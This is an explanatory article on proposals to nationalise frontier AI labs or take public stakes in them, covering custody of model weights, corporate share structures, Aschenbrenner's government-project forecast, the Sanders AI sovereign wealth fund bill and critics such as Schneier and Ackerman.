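# Nationalising frontier AI research: public custody of model intellectual property and alliance membership

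## What would be transferred, and what public custody means

Nationalising frontier AI research means transferring the most advanced work on artificial intelligence from private companies to one government or several acting together. No government has done this. It would apply to frontier labs, the few companies able to train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The best known (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are American or have an American parent, so the debate is largely about what the United States should do and what its allies could expect from it.

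The fullest version of the plan has three steps. First, a state takes control of the research and decides which models the labs train and what happens to them afterwards. A public body then takes custody of the model intellectual property, which means the models and the code, data and unpublished methods behind them. Finally, allied countries get access to what that body holds if they join the arrangement and keep its rules.

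Most proposals cover only part of this. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for the state to seize the companies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the third step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation of the 1960s. The members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A related plan, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a public-private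 partnership, and that participants be rewarded with access to advanced chips.

Public custody, the middle step, means that a public body possesses the model intellectual property and decides who may use, copy or change it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a government that obtains a model from a company only shares possession of it until the company deletes its own copies, including any on the servers of the cloud providers that host the model. Anyone designing a custody arrangement therefore has to decide whether the public copy will be the only one, and who may run, retrain or share it.

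### The parts of a frontier lab

The model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are central to a lab's work. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and can change how it behaves with some further training.

Making the next model takes much more than the weights. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, lists datasets, systems for generating artificial training data, training routines, details of model design and the software that tests the results. Companies protect most of this as trade secrets, which are information that has value because competitors lack it. The law protects a trade secret only as long as its owner takes reasonable care to keep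 it secret. A government could copy this material as easily as the weights, but using it is harder. As jhallard points out, a lab can use extra chips immediately, whereas a method tuned to one company's model design may not work well in another's.

Computing power is physical, consisting of chips, buildings, land, cooling equipment, grid connections and sometimes gas turbines. A state can buy or seize a data centre but cannot copy one, and the lab that uses it may not own it. Google runs its own data centres, but Anthropic has depended on other companies' machines and first disclosed plans for data centres of its own in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took the $567 billion figure from that filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the same document to put the company's commitments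 at roughly $800 billion; the two figures presumably count different things. On either figure, a government that took over Anthropic would acquire many contracts for computing power but, for now, few of the machines.

Much of what a lab's staff know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that isn't written down. In jhallard's account, researchers choose the settings for a training run partly on instinct, and sometimes get excellent results that nobody at the lab can explain. A government can't seize this knowledge as it could a server, and it can't force anyone to work hard. Researchers in California can also leave for a competitor at any time, because the state doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. A government could hire them, but a group of expensive hires isn't the same as the team they came from. Meta recruited leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of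 millions of dollars, but had still not caught up with the top American labs when jhallard wrote in 2026. Staff knowledge may matter less over time, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, which would move more of the work into software that a government could copy.

Customers also matter, though less obviously, because their use of a lab's products supplies data for training the next models. A transfer of ownership does not oblige them to stay.

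### Four meanings of nationalisation

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, says the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it explains, and asks instead who has custody of a model, who controls access to it and who may release it. A government can own shares in a lab, own its assets, hold a copy of the weights, or decide on training and release, and it can do any one of these without the others.

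In an ordinary company, shares carry profits and votes in the same proportion. Porcaro (2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* A government that took 51% of the shares for $102 million could appoint and dismiss the board. Few leading AI companies work this way. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders and other leaders hold shares with ten votes each, while other investors' shares have one vote or none. A nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI's stock but appoints the entire board.

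Anthropic goes furthest in separating control from economic ownership. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its listing, describes a single "Class F" share for a company owned by its co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the directors through "Class T" stock, which also has no economic rights. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A government that acquired half of the ordinary voting shares and nothing else would have about a quarter of the general vote and no say in choosing most of the board. If it acquired the Class F and Class T shares instead, it would control the company, as Porcaro observes, without owning any of its economic value. He raises this as a risk that investors may have missed, not as a policy he recommends.

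Proposals for public shareholding differ in how much control they seek. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a separate public fund hold any such stake, with its votes capped or suspended, so that citizens share in the profits while the state stays out of management. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock and use the votes, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

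Owning the assets means having title to the data centres, code and secrets, whoever holds the company's shares. Full public ownership would include both the assets and the shares. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes one version, in which the two companies would become national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. In a partial transfer, such as the proposed *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, companies would contribute a portion of their intellectual property to a consortium that member states manage, and would otherwise stay in business.

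Holding a copy of the weights gives a government more independence than using a model through the company's service, which the company can restrict or switch off. The government could keep the copy on its own secure computers, or a third party could hold it in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions. Kalash suggests escrow for "essential model infrastructure" in return for public support. But Schneier on Security puts the useful life of a frontier model at months, so a copy would soon be out of date. A copy also behaves as the company trained it. jhallard imagines the Pentagon obtaining Anthropic's newest model on its own terms and then finding that it refuses certain military and surveillance tasks. In this scenario, the refusals come from the model's training rather than an outside filter, so officials cannot switch them off and have to go back to the lab for retraining.

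A government can decide which models are trained and released without owning them, and American practice in 2026 has moved in this direction. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day route for frontier labs to give the federal government access to models before release. The government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, after learning of a possible way round its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The company remained private throughout, and The Cairo Review judged that the episode left it unclear who has the authority to hold back a model. In 2024, the essay *Soft Nationalization* had predicted growing control of this kind and given it its usual name.

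The table shows what each main type of proposal would move to the state.

| Type of proposal | Shares | Assets | Copy of the weights | Training and release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small passive stake (Moon; Kalash) | A few per cent | No | No; escrow possible | No |
| Half the stock, with votes (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office) | Yes | No | No | In part, through votes |
| Soft nationalisation (*Soft Nationalization*; The Cairo Review) | Usually not | No | Sometimes | In part |
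| Controlling shares only (Porcaro) | Votes without profits | No | Through the company | Yes |
| Full public ownership (Ackerman; Schneier on Security) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the labs' intellectual property (*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*) | No | In part | Depends on what labs contribute | In the consortium |
| Allied project (Forethought; Belfield) | In the project, not the labs | Jointly | Jointly | Jointly |

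An allied project differs somewhat from the others because it could train its own models. The member states would then hold the weights from the start, and companies would not have to hand over their existing models unless the founding treaty required it.

### Who holds the leading models

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading labs have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because the model was good at finding security flaws.

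Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are some months behind the leading closed models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. Public custody would do little for an open-weight model, since no authority can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The proposals therefore concern the closed models of a few companies and the models those companies train next.

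### Timeline

The idea spread from essays to draft laws and presidential remarks within about three years.

- 2023: The AI strategist Charles Jennings urges the United States in Politico "to nationalize key parts of AI", as *What AI nationalization could really look like* recounts.
- 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI requires developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
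- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, forecasts a government-led AI project in the essay *Situational Awareness*.
- 2024: *Soft Nationalization* argues that Washington will tighten its control step by step and treat a full takeover as a last resort.
- July 2025: Belfield proposes an allied public-private partnership under American leadership.
- February 2026: The US Department of War, in a dispute over military uses of Claude, threatens to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and then labels the company a supply chain risk.
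- First half of 2026: A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump speaks of making the public partners in AI companies and says "It would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported.
- 18 June 2026: Sanders releases his bill, which covers AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).
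- 2 July 2026: News outlets report Altman's idea of a 5% public stake.
- 30 October 2026: Ackerman calls for nationalisation of the AI companies.
- 2 November 2026: After readers take the column for a bailout plan, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, specifies confiscation.

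## The national security case for a government project

The national security case rests on the claim that AI will determine which states hold military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues this at length in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, could be decisive in a war. He also thinks superintelligence will probably have made the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. One threat he describes is a swarm of stealthy drones that destroys a country's nuclear forces before anyone can launch them. He puts superintelligence in the same category as nuclear weapons and finds it absurd to leave its development to a start-up.

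The lab that trains such a model also has to keep it from being stolen. Aschenbrenner argues that if China's Ministry of State Security made the weights its top target, a private company probably couldn't protect them. Adequate protection would mean vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, having them work in rooms cleared for classified work, limiting their freedom to leave, and guarding the data centres against attack. He considers this almost enough reason by itself for a government project. A lab that slows down to make its model safe gains little if a rival is running a stolen copy without the same precautions.

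*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a programme, goes further and calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. China is about seven months behind, a figure that Mahmood also gave in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026. This lag counts somewhat against the strongest version of the claim, because a state that could take the newest weights at will ought to be closer, unless it is hiding what it has or lacks the chips to use it.

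The better-documented losses come from extraction, which usually means asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Moving the weights to a military site would not prevent extraction as long as somebody sold access to the model.

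Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should control what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon in existence. A chief executive might be able to stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, since AI would by then be doing most of the staff's work. He points out that the American military could already seize power, but is prevented by laws, courts and habits of obedience that have lasted for more than two centuries. The labs' own governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

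OpenAI claims the authority to withhold models from the government. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She answered "No" and added, "We control which models we deploy".

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

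Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that the government will step in whether or not anyone thinks it should. He compares this to early 2020, when officials dismissed the coronavirus for weeks and then, within a month, shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of GDP.

He expects the trigger to be growing agreement among scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations, such as a model autonomously hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons, would help bring this about. The discovery that Chinese agents had infiltrated the labs might add to the alarm. In his scenario, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027, and officials start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.

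The project starts between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers move to a secure location, and construction begins on a trillion-dollar computing cluster. An "intelligence explosion" follows in 2028 or 2029, as AI systems take over AI research and make years of progress in months, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalisation is possible but not required. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs might more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) enter a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join in some form.

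Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the companies would return to civilian business once the dangerous period was over. Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner, and he expects private firms to develop civilian uses of superintelligence in the same way while the government keeps the military uses. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. This description fits the plan's scale better than its legal form. Aschenbrenner notes that the plan would leave more in private hands than the nuclear weapons programme does, since no company may possess a finished warhead.

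His dates run to 2028, so most of the unmet predictions have not yet failed.

| Prediction | Predicted date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Met, at least in mathematics and programming |
| A frightening demonstration of AI's abilities | Before the project begins | Met for hacking, by Anthropic's Mythos |
| Discovery of Chinese infiltration of the labs | Undated; "perhaps" | Alleged, but without a public scandal at a lab |
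| Alarm in Washington and talk of a Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Largely met; the talk began in 2024 |
| The labs merge into a national effort | Late 2026–28 | Not met |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Late 2026–28 | Not met; private capital pays for the build-out |
| The core research team moves to a secure site | Late 2026–28 | Not met |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | Undated | Not met |

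Mythos had roughly the effect he described. Pethokoukis (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Vice President JD Vance was worried enough to call in the heads of the AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. In May, more than 60 allies of President Trump wrote to him asking that models be tested and approved before release, according to Stoica (2026).

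The government then began to control releases, but it did not start a project of its own. Besides restricting Claude Fable 5, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, as Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* recounts. The newsletter complains that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a lab had to do to win approval. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would be late and clumsy, so this episode doesn't count against him, but it does show that an alarmed government can get a good deal of control over the labs without merging them.

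The biggest espionage scandal of late 2026 involved the chip company Nvidia. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that some $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, and that the head of one Nvidia customer faces allegations of spying for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed the customer's head was a spy. The Commerce Department responded to the wider problem with a rule on remote access to chips, but the scandal did not lead to a takeover of the AI labs.

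### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme

The idea reached Congress well before Aschenbrenner expected. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, published its annual report in November 2024. One chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

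They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, but added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first standard but not the second, so it is unclear when the programme would have succeeded.

The commissioners asked for two measures. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders suppliers must fill first. Despite its name, the plan was mostly about speeding up government purchasing, and neither measure would transfer ownership of anything. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave faster permits for data centres as an example of what a public-private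 partnership could do, in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

The chapter's key findings don't support Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. According to these findings, the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and China was having "mixed success". The commissioners did note many Chinese efforts to build advanced models and pointed to earlier national programmes, including the one that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. This is evidence that China could organise a crash programme for AGI, but not that it had started one.

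*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later work by the Commission's own staff, instead describes a Chinese strategy of winning through widespread adoption, in which cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics and produce data for the next models. The Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply human-level ability, which may explain some of the confusion. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks chips. If the shortage is the reason, a larger chip supply could change the strategy.

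In November 2026 a House committee concluded that Beijing wants control of every layer of AI technology, partly to strengthen its military, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). This is some evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but a country can want its own chips and models without doing so. Chan, who testified to Congress in April, argued that if the contest depended on computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would hold the decisive advantage.

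The Commission moved on to other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In 2026 its main proposals on AI were security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and tighter conditions on chip exports, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

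### Jennings and the Atomic Energy Commission

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that some people who invoked the Manhattan Project wanted a similar project to advance AI, while others wanted one to keep AI within safe limits. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, belongs mostly to the second group.

Jennings's 2023 essay for Politico, which Portside republished as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, begins in 2014, when his lab was training an image-recognition system called NeuralEye. A colleague showed it a photograph of his eight-year-old son, and the system ranked the boy's father as the third-closest match among 14,000 faces. Jennings could see no resemblance, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm couldn't explain the result. Jennings concluded that laws requiring companies to explain their models would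 achieve little, and that Congress could not write safeguards fast enough for systems that nobody understands.

He rejected three alternatives. He argued that a pause in development would mainly benefit China, that ordinary regulation would be too slow, and that leaving AI to the market would be like President Truman "entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse". He proposed a "Humane AI Commission", run by AI experts and kept as far from politics as possible, with federal control over the most advanced models.

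The precedent was the Atomic Energy Commission, which Truman set up in 1946. In Tanglao's (2024) summary, the commission owned the core of the nuclear programme but left much of the work to contractors. A similar arrangement for AI would put the most powerful models in public custody while companies went on building and running them. A reply in The Hill called the commission a cautionary tale and argued for open experimentation with light regulation.

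By 2026 Jennings had scaled his proposal back considerably, to a licensing system. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he compares frontier models to new medicines. Companies would develop the models and keep the intellectual property, but would have to convince a panel of experts that they were safe before release. He still thinks AI is too powerful to leave to a few competing chief executives.

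### Nationalisation as a contingency in draft laws

The "potential nationalization" clause in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill also appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models, and companies would have to take part before deploying them. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill names nationalisation as one option.

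The clause would therefore require officials to plan, but it would not transfer any property or give anyone the power to take over a company. Congress has not passed either text.

### What would have to be true

The case for a government project depends on several premises, and someone could accept a few of them and still reject the conclusion.

1. **A lead of months in AI gives a decisive military advantage.** This is false if rivals can catch up or build defences before the leader can use its advantage. The present American lead over China is a weak test, because the claim is about superintelligence.
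2. **A hostile state is racing to build superintelligence, or would steal it.** Large Chinese training runs, and chips and money set aside for them, would support the first half. Confirmed thefts of weights would support the second.
3. **A government project would keep secrets that companies cannot.** It isn't enough to show that the labs are insecure, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project too. A fair test would have the same expert attackers try to steal weights from a lab and from a government site.
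4. **A government chain of command is safer than a company's.** One can compare how many people would have to cooperate in an unlawful use of the model under each arrangement, and who could stop them.
5. **Contracts, security rules and control over releases are not enough.** If a private lab under such rules could withstand a serious attempt at theft and could not deploy a dangerous model without approval, most of the security case would be an argument for regulation.
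6. **The project would keep the researchers and the pace of the labs it replaced.** Departures of key staff and delays to the next model would be early signs that it had not.

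## The case for public ownership on grounds of democracy and shared wealth

Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission want the state involved mainly because of China. On the American left, the argument starts with how companies made the models. Companies trained them, mostly without asking or paying, on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people had produced. According to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026), Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote in the New York Times that this amounts to theft and that "It's time for us to reclaim it". Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the socialist version of the claim, that "The public built AI".

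Senator Bernie Sanders also objects that fewer than a dozen unelected people, whom his office calls "Big Tech oligarchs", now decide the future of a technology that could change everyone's work.

The complaint about training data is mostly an argument for sharing the money. It isn't obvious why having a novel in a dataset should give the novelist's government a vote on which model a company trains next. The complaint also applies to people abroad, since British novelists and Japanese programmers supplied data too, and an American fund would pay them nothing. The worry about concentrated power is a better argument for public control, because it would apply equally to a lab that had licensed all its training data.

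Supporters often point to Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue for decades ($3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that Alaska and Norway already owned their oil, whereas an AI fund would take shares from private holders. Senator Sanders would answer this by having Congress declare AI "a public resource", which assumes the point in dispute.

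### The Sanders bill

His plan is a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. It would tax AI companies 50% of their stock, payable in newly issued shares rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 200 million. A shareholder who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

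Under the bill, a company that issued more shares after the initial tax, including to its own staff, would owe the fund a matching number, although the senator's office describes the tax as "one-time". Buying back shares beforehand wouldn't reduce the tax, and moving the company's headquarters abroad usually wouldn't either. A company that paid too little would owe enough to bring the public's holding to 60%.

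The tax would fall on any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This includes chip makers and cloud providers as well as frontier labs, and Nvidia would probably be the largest contributor. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the two could not share directors afterwards. Google, for example, would have to separate its search engine from the models and data centres that search already depends on.

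The fund would get shares of every class in proportion, so founders could not use special voting stock to keep it out. At Anthropic, the fund would apparently get half the votes attached to the founders' Class F share and half of the Class T stock, which elects most of the board. The result at OpenAI is less clear because it depends on whether the nonprofit parent's right to appoint the board counts as stock. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but to pass anything it would need the support of at least one other shareholder, which it would usually find in a company with thousands of small investors.

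An "Independent Commission for Democratic AI" would cast these votes and elect as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would have to sell any AI shares they owned, publish their votes every quarter, and stay out of the industry for five years after leaving. These rules protect the commission better from a president than from a congressional majority, because the leaders of a party that led both chambers would write all seven lists.

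The commission's directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. But the commission could not use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This restriction could interfere with one of the bill's main purposes. Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but voting for the same delay at both OpenAI and Anthropic might well count as coordination.

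In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a second bill that would regulate AI more directly, without public ownership. It would ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval for deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

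### Where the dividend would come from

Senator Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States.

The cash for these payments would be hard to find, because the bill says they must not require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Private shareholders would hold the other half of the stock and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. OpenAI is losing money, so the fund's shares could be worth a great deal for years before it paid anyone $1,000.

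The office also states that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the stock, but the fund would still shrink, and so would any payments based on its value. Another clause forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

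The bill has not become law, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Senator Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### The smaller stakes that OpenAI and Trump discussed

Lichtenberg reported that Sam Altman was privately pitching a government stake to administration officials well before the senator announced his plan, and that Altman later talked to the senator about how their ideas overlapped. A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

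Altman wanted the other labs to give similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes one option, which was to put the shares in "Trump accounts", the federal investment accounts for children. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's idea | Trump's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 50% | 5% | No fixed figure |
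| Compulsory | Yes | No | No |
| Voting power | Half of every class | Too small for control | Not settled |
| Who benefits | The public, through payments and services | Households, perhaps through investment accounts | "The American public" |
| Position in December 2026 | Not passed | No completed deal | No completed deal |

*Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "certain things" weren't "that far apart" when he compared his economic views with the senator's. Their methods differ, since Trump wants companies to volunteer. But when news of the 5% idea came out, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, so the company had reasons to volunteer that had little to do with sharing wealth. In the Techdirt column, Mike Masnick describes this as a president "demanding a cut".

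The talks seem to have faded. Trump's first remarks in June surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, and a former White House aide called them an "opening move". People close to the discussions didn't know what legal mechanism companies would use to hand over shares, and several warned that the deal might never happen, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*.

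In early July, Trump hinted at an industry "contribution" but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). The plan was still under discussion on 21 July, when Mike Bloomberg attacked it (Roytburg, 2026, *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*). On 29 September, the White House announced an industry pledge that Mark Zuckerberg had helped to shape, according to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. By early December, no completed share deal had emerged, and neither side had publicly ended the talks.

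### Why shares do not bring custody of the weights

A company's shareholders own the company, and the company owns the model, so even someone with half of Anthropic's stock would have no right to take the weights. The Sanders bill would not transfer weights, code or data to the government. Lab employees would still hold the files, on computers that the labs own or rent.

Board votes could lead to custody indirectly. The commission's directors could propose that a company deposit each new model with a public body, and they might succeed if they held half the board's votes, whereas a 5% shareholder could only request it. The directors would have to do this company by company, and each deposit would rest on a corporate decision that a later board could reverse.

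Shares would do even less for allied countries. The Sanders bill would send the proceeds to Americans and has no provision for another government to join the fund or use the models. A plan to share custody among allies would need its own rules about who holds the weights, whether or not the public also owned stock.

### Schneier and Nathan Sanders against the fund

Some of the sharpest criticism of the senator's plan came from Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, who share his aims and agree that the concentration of power among a few owners is the most urgent risk from AI. In June, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that owning shares would make the government behave like an investor. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's holding would double too, so officials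 would be tempted to promote chip sales and go easy on regulation. They suspect this is why AI billionaires are so relaxed about giving up stock.

Their main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies without having pushed them towards greener policies. The comparison is a bit loose, because the fund invests abroad, while Norway's dependence on oil comes mostly from taxes and direct state ownership of oil assets at home.

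They also point to American public pension funds, whose legal duty to earn returns overrides other goals. The bill, published ten days after their reply, partly answers this by letting the public's directors put safety above profit. The political temptation would remain, because voters who receive a yearly payment would want it to grow. The Decoder raises a similar concern about OpenAI's 5%, that a government that owns part of a company has a reason to rescue it with public money.

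Sanders and Schneier would pursue the two goals separately. Taxes on data centres' energy use, or on the text that models process, would raise money. Governments would influence how companies behave by building a "public option", meaning publicly run models that private ones have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model built by public researchers on a public supercomputer with licensed data. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best American models on performance. This weakens their case considerably, because a public option can't put much pressure on a frontier lab if customers don't see it as a substitute.

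### National laboratories if the markets fail

By August the two had gone much further, proposing in an essay on Schneier on Security that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the United States should take them over and run them as public agencies.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the labs could plausibly fail because a frontier model is expensive to train and a newer one replaces it within months, leaving little time to earn the money back. The best models are also much alike, business customers are learning to use them sparingly, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. But if the labs' products are nearly interchangeable with free ones, it's less clear what the public would gain by owning the labs. Schneier and Sanders answer that the labs have exceptional staff and that a great many people would miss their products.

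The plan would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress as part of a federal research budget of about $200 billion. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and staff would accept civil-service pay or leave.

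The new agencies would also publish more about their models, use only properly licensed data, limit the resources spent on training, and drop the goal of AGI. Aschenbrenner wants nearly the reverse, a secret programme that reaches superintelligence before China does. Both plans would put a government in charge of frontier research, but somebody who supports one has little reason to support the other.

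Investors have so far not rejected either OpenAI or Anthropic. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares as of its October filing. Lichtenberg's figures from June show how different the two businesses are. OpenAI projected internally that it would lose $14 billion in 2026, while Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was close to $47 billion, roughly 47 times the level of early 2025.

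Anthropic's planned spending on computing power, up to $567 billion, is about twelve years of its revenue at the May rate. If sales keep growing quickly, the company can probably afford this. If customers move to cheaper open models, the condition in the August essay could come true suddenly. It would help to know what counts as failure, because a company can lose half its market value and still train models, but one that can't pay its cloud providers has to stop.

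### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman doesn't think the public should wait for a crash. In his October column, he cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Either people like Hubinger are right and a few companies are building something that could end humanity, or the companies are exaggerating to sell shares. Ackerman thinks nobody outside the labs can tell which is true, and that the owners are unfit to hold the technology either way.

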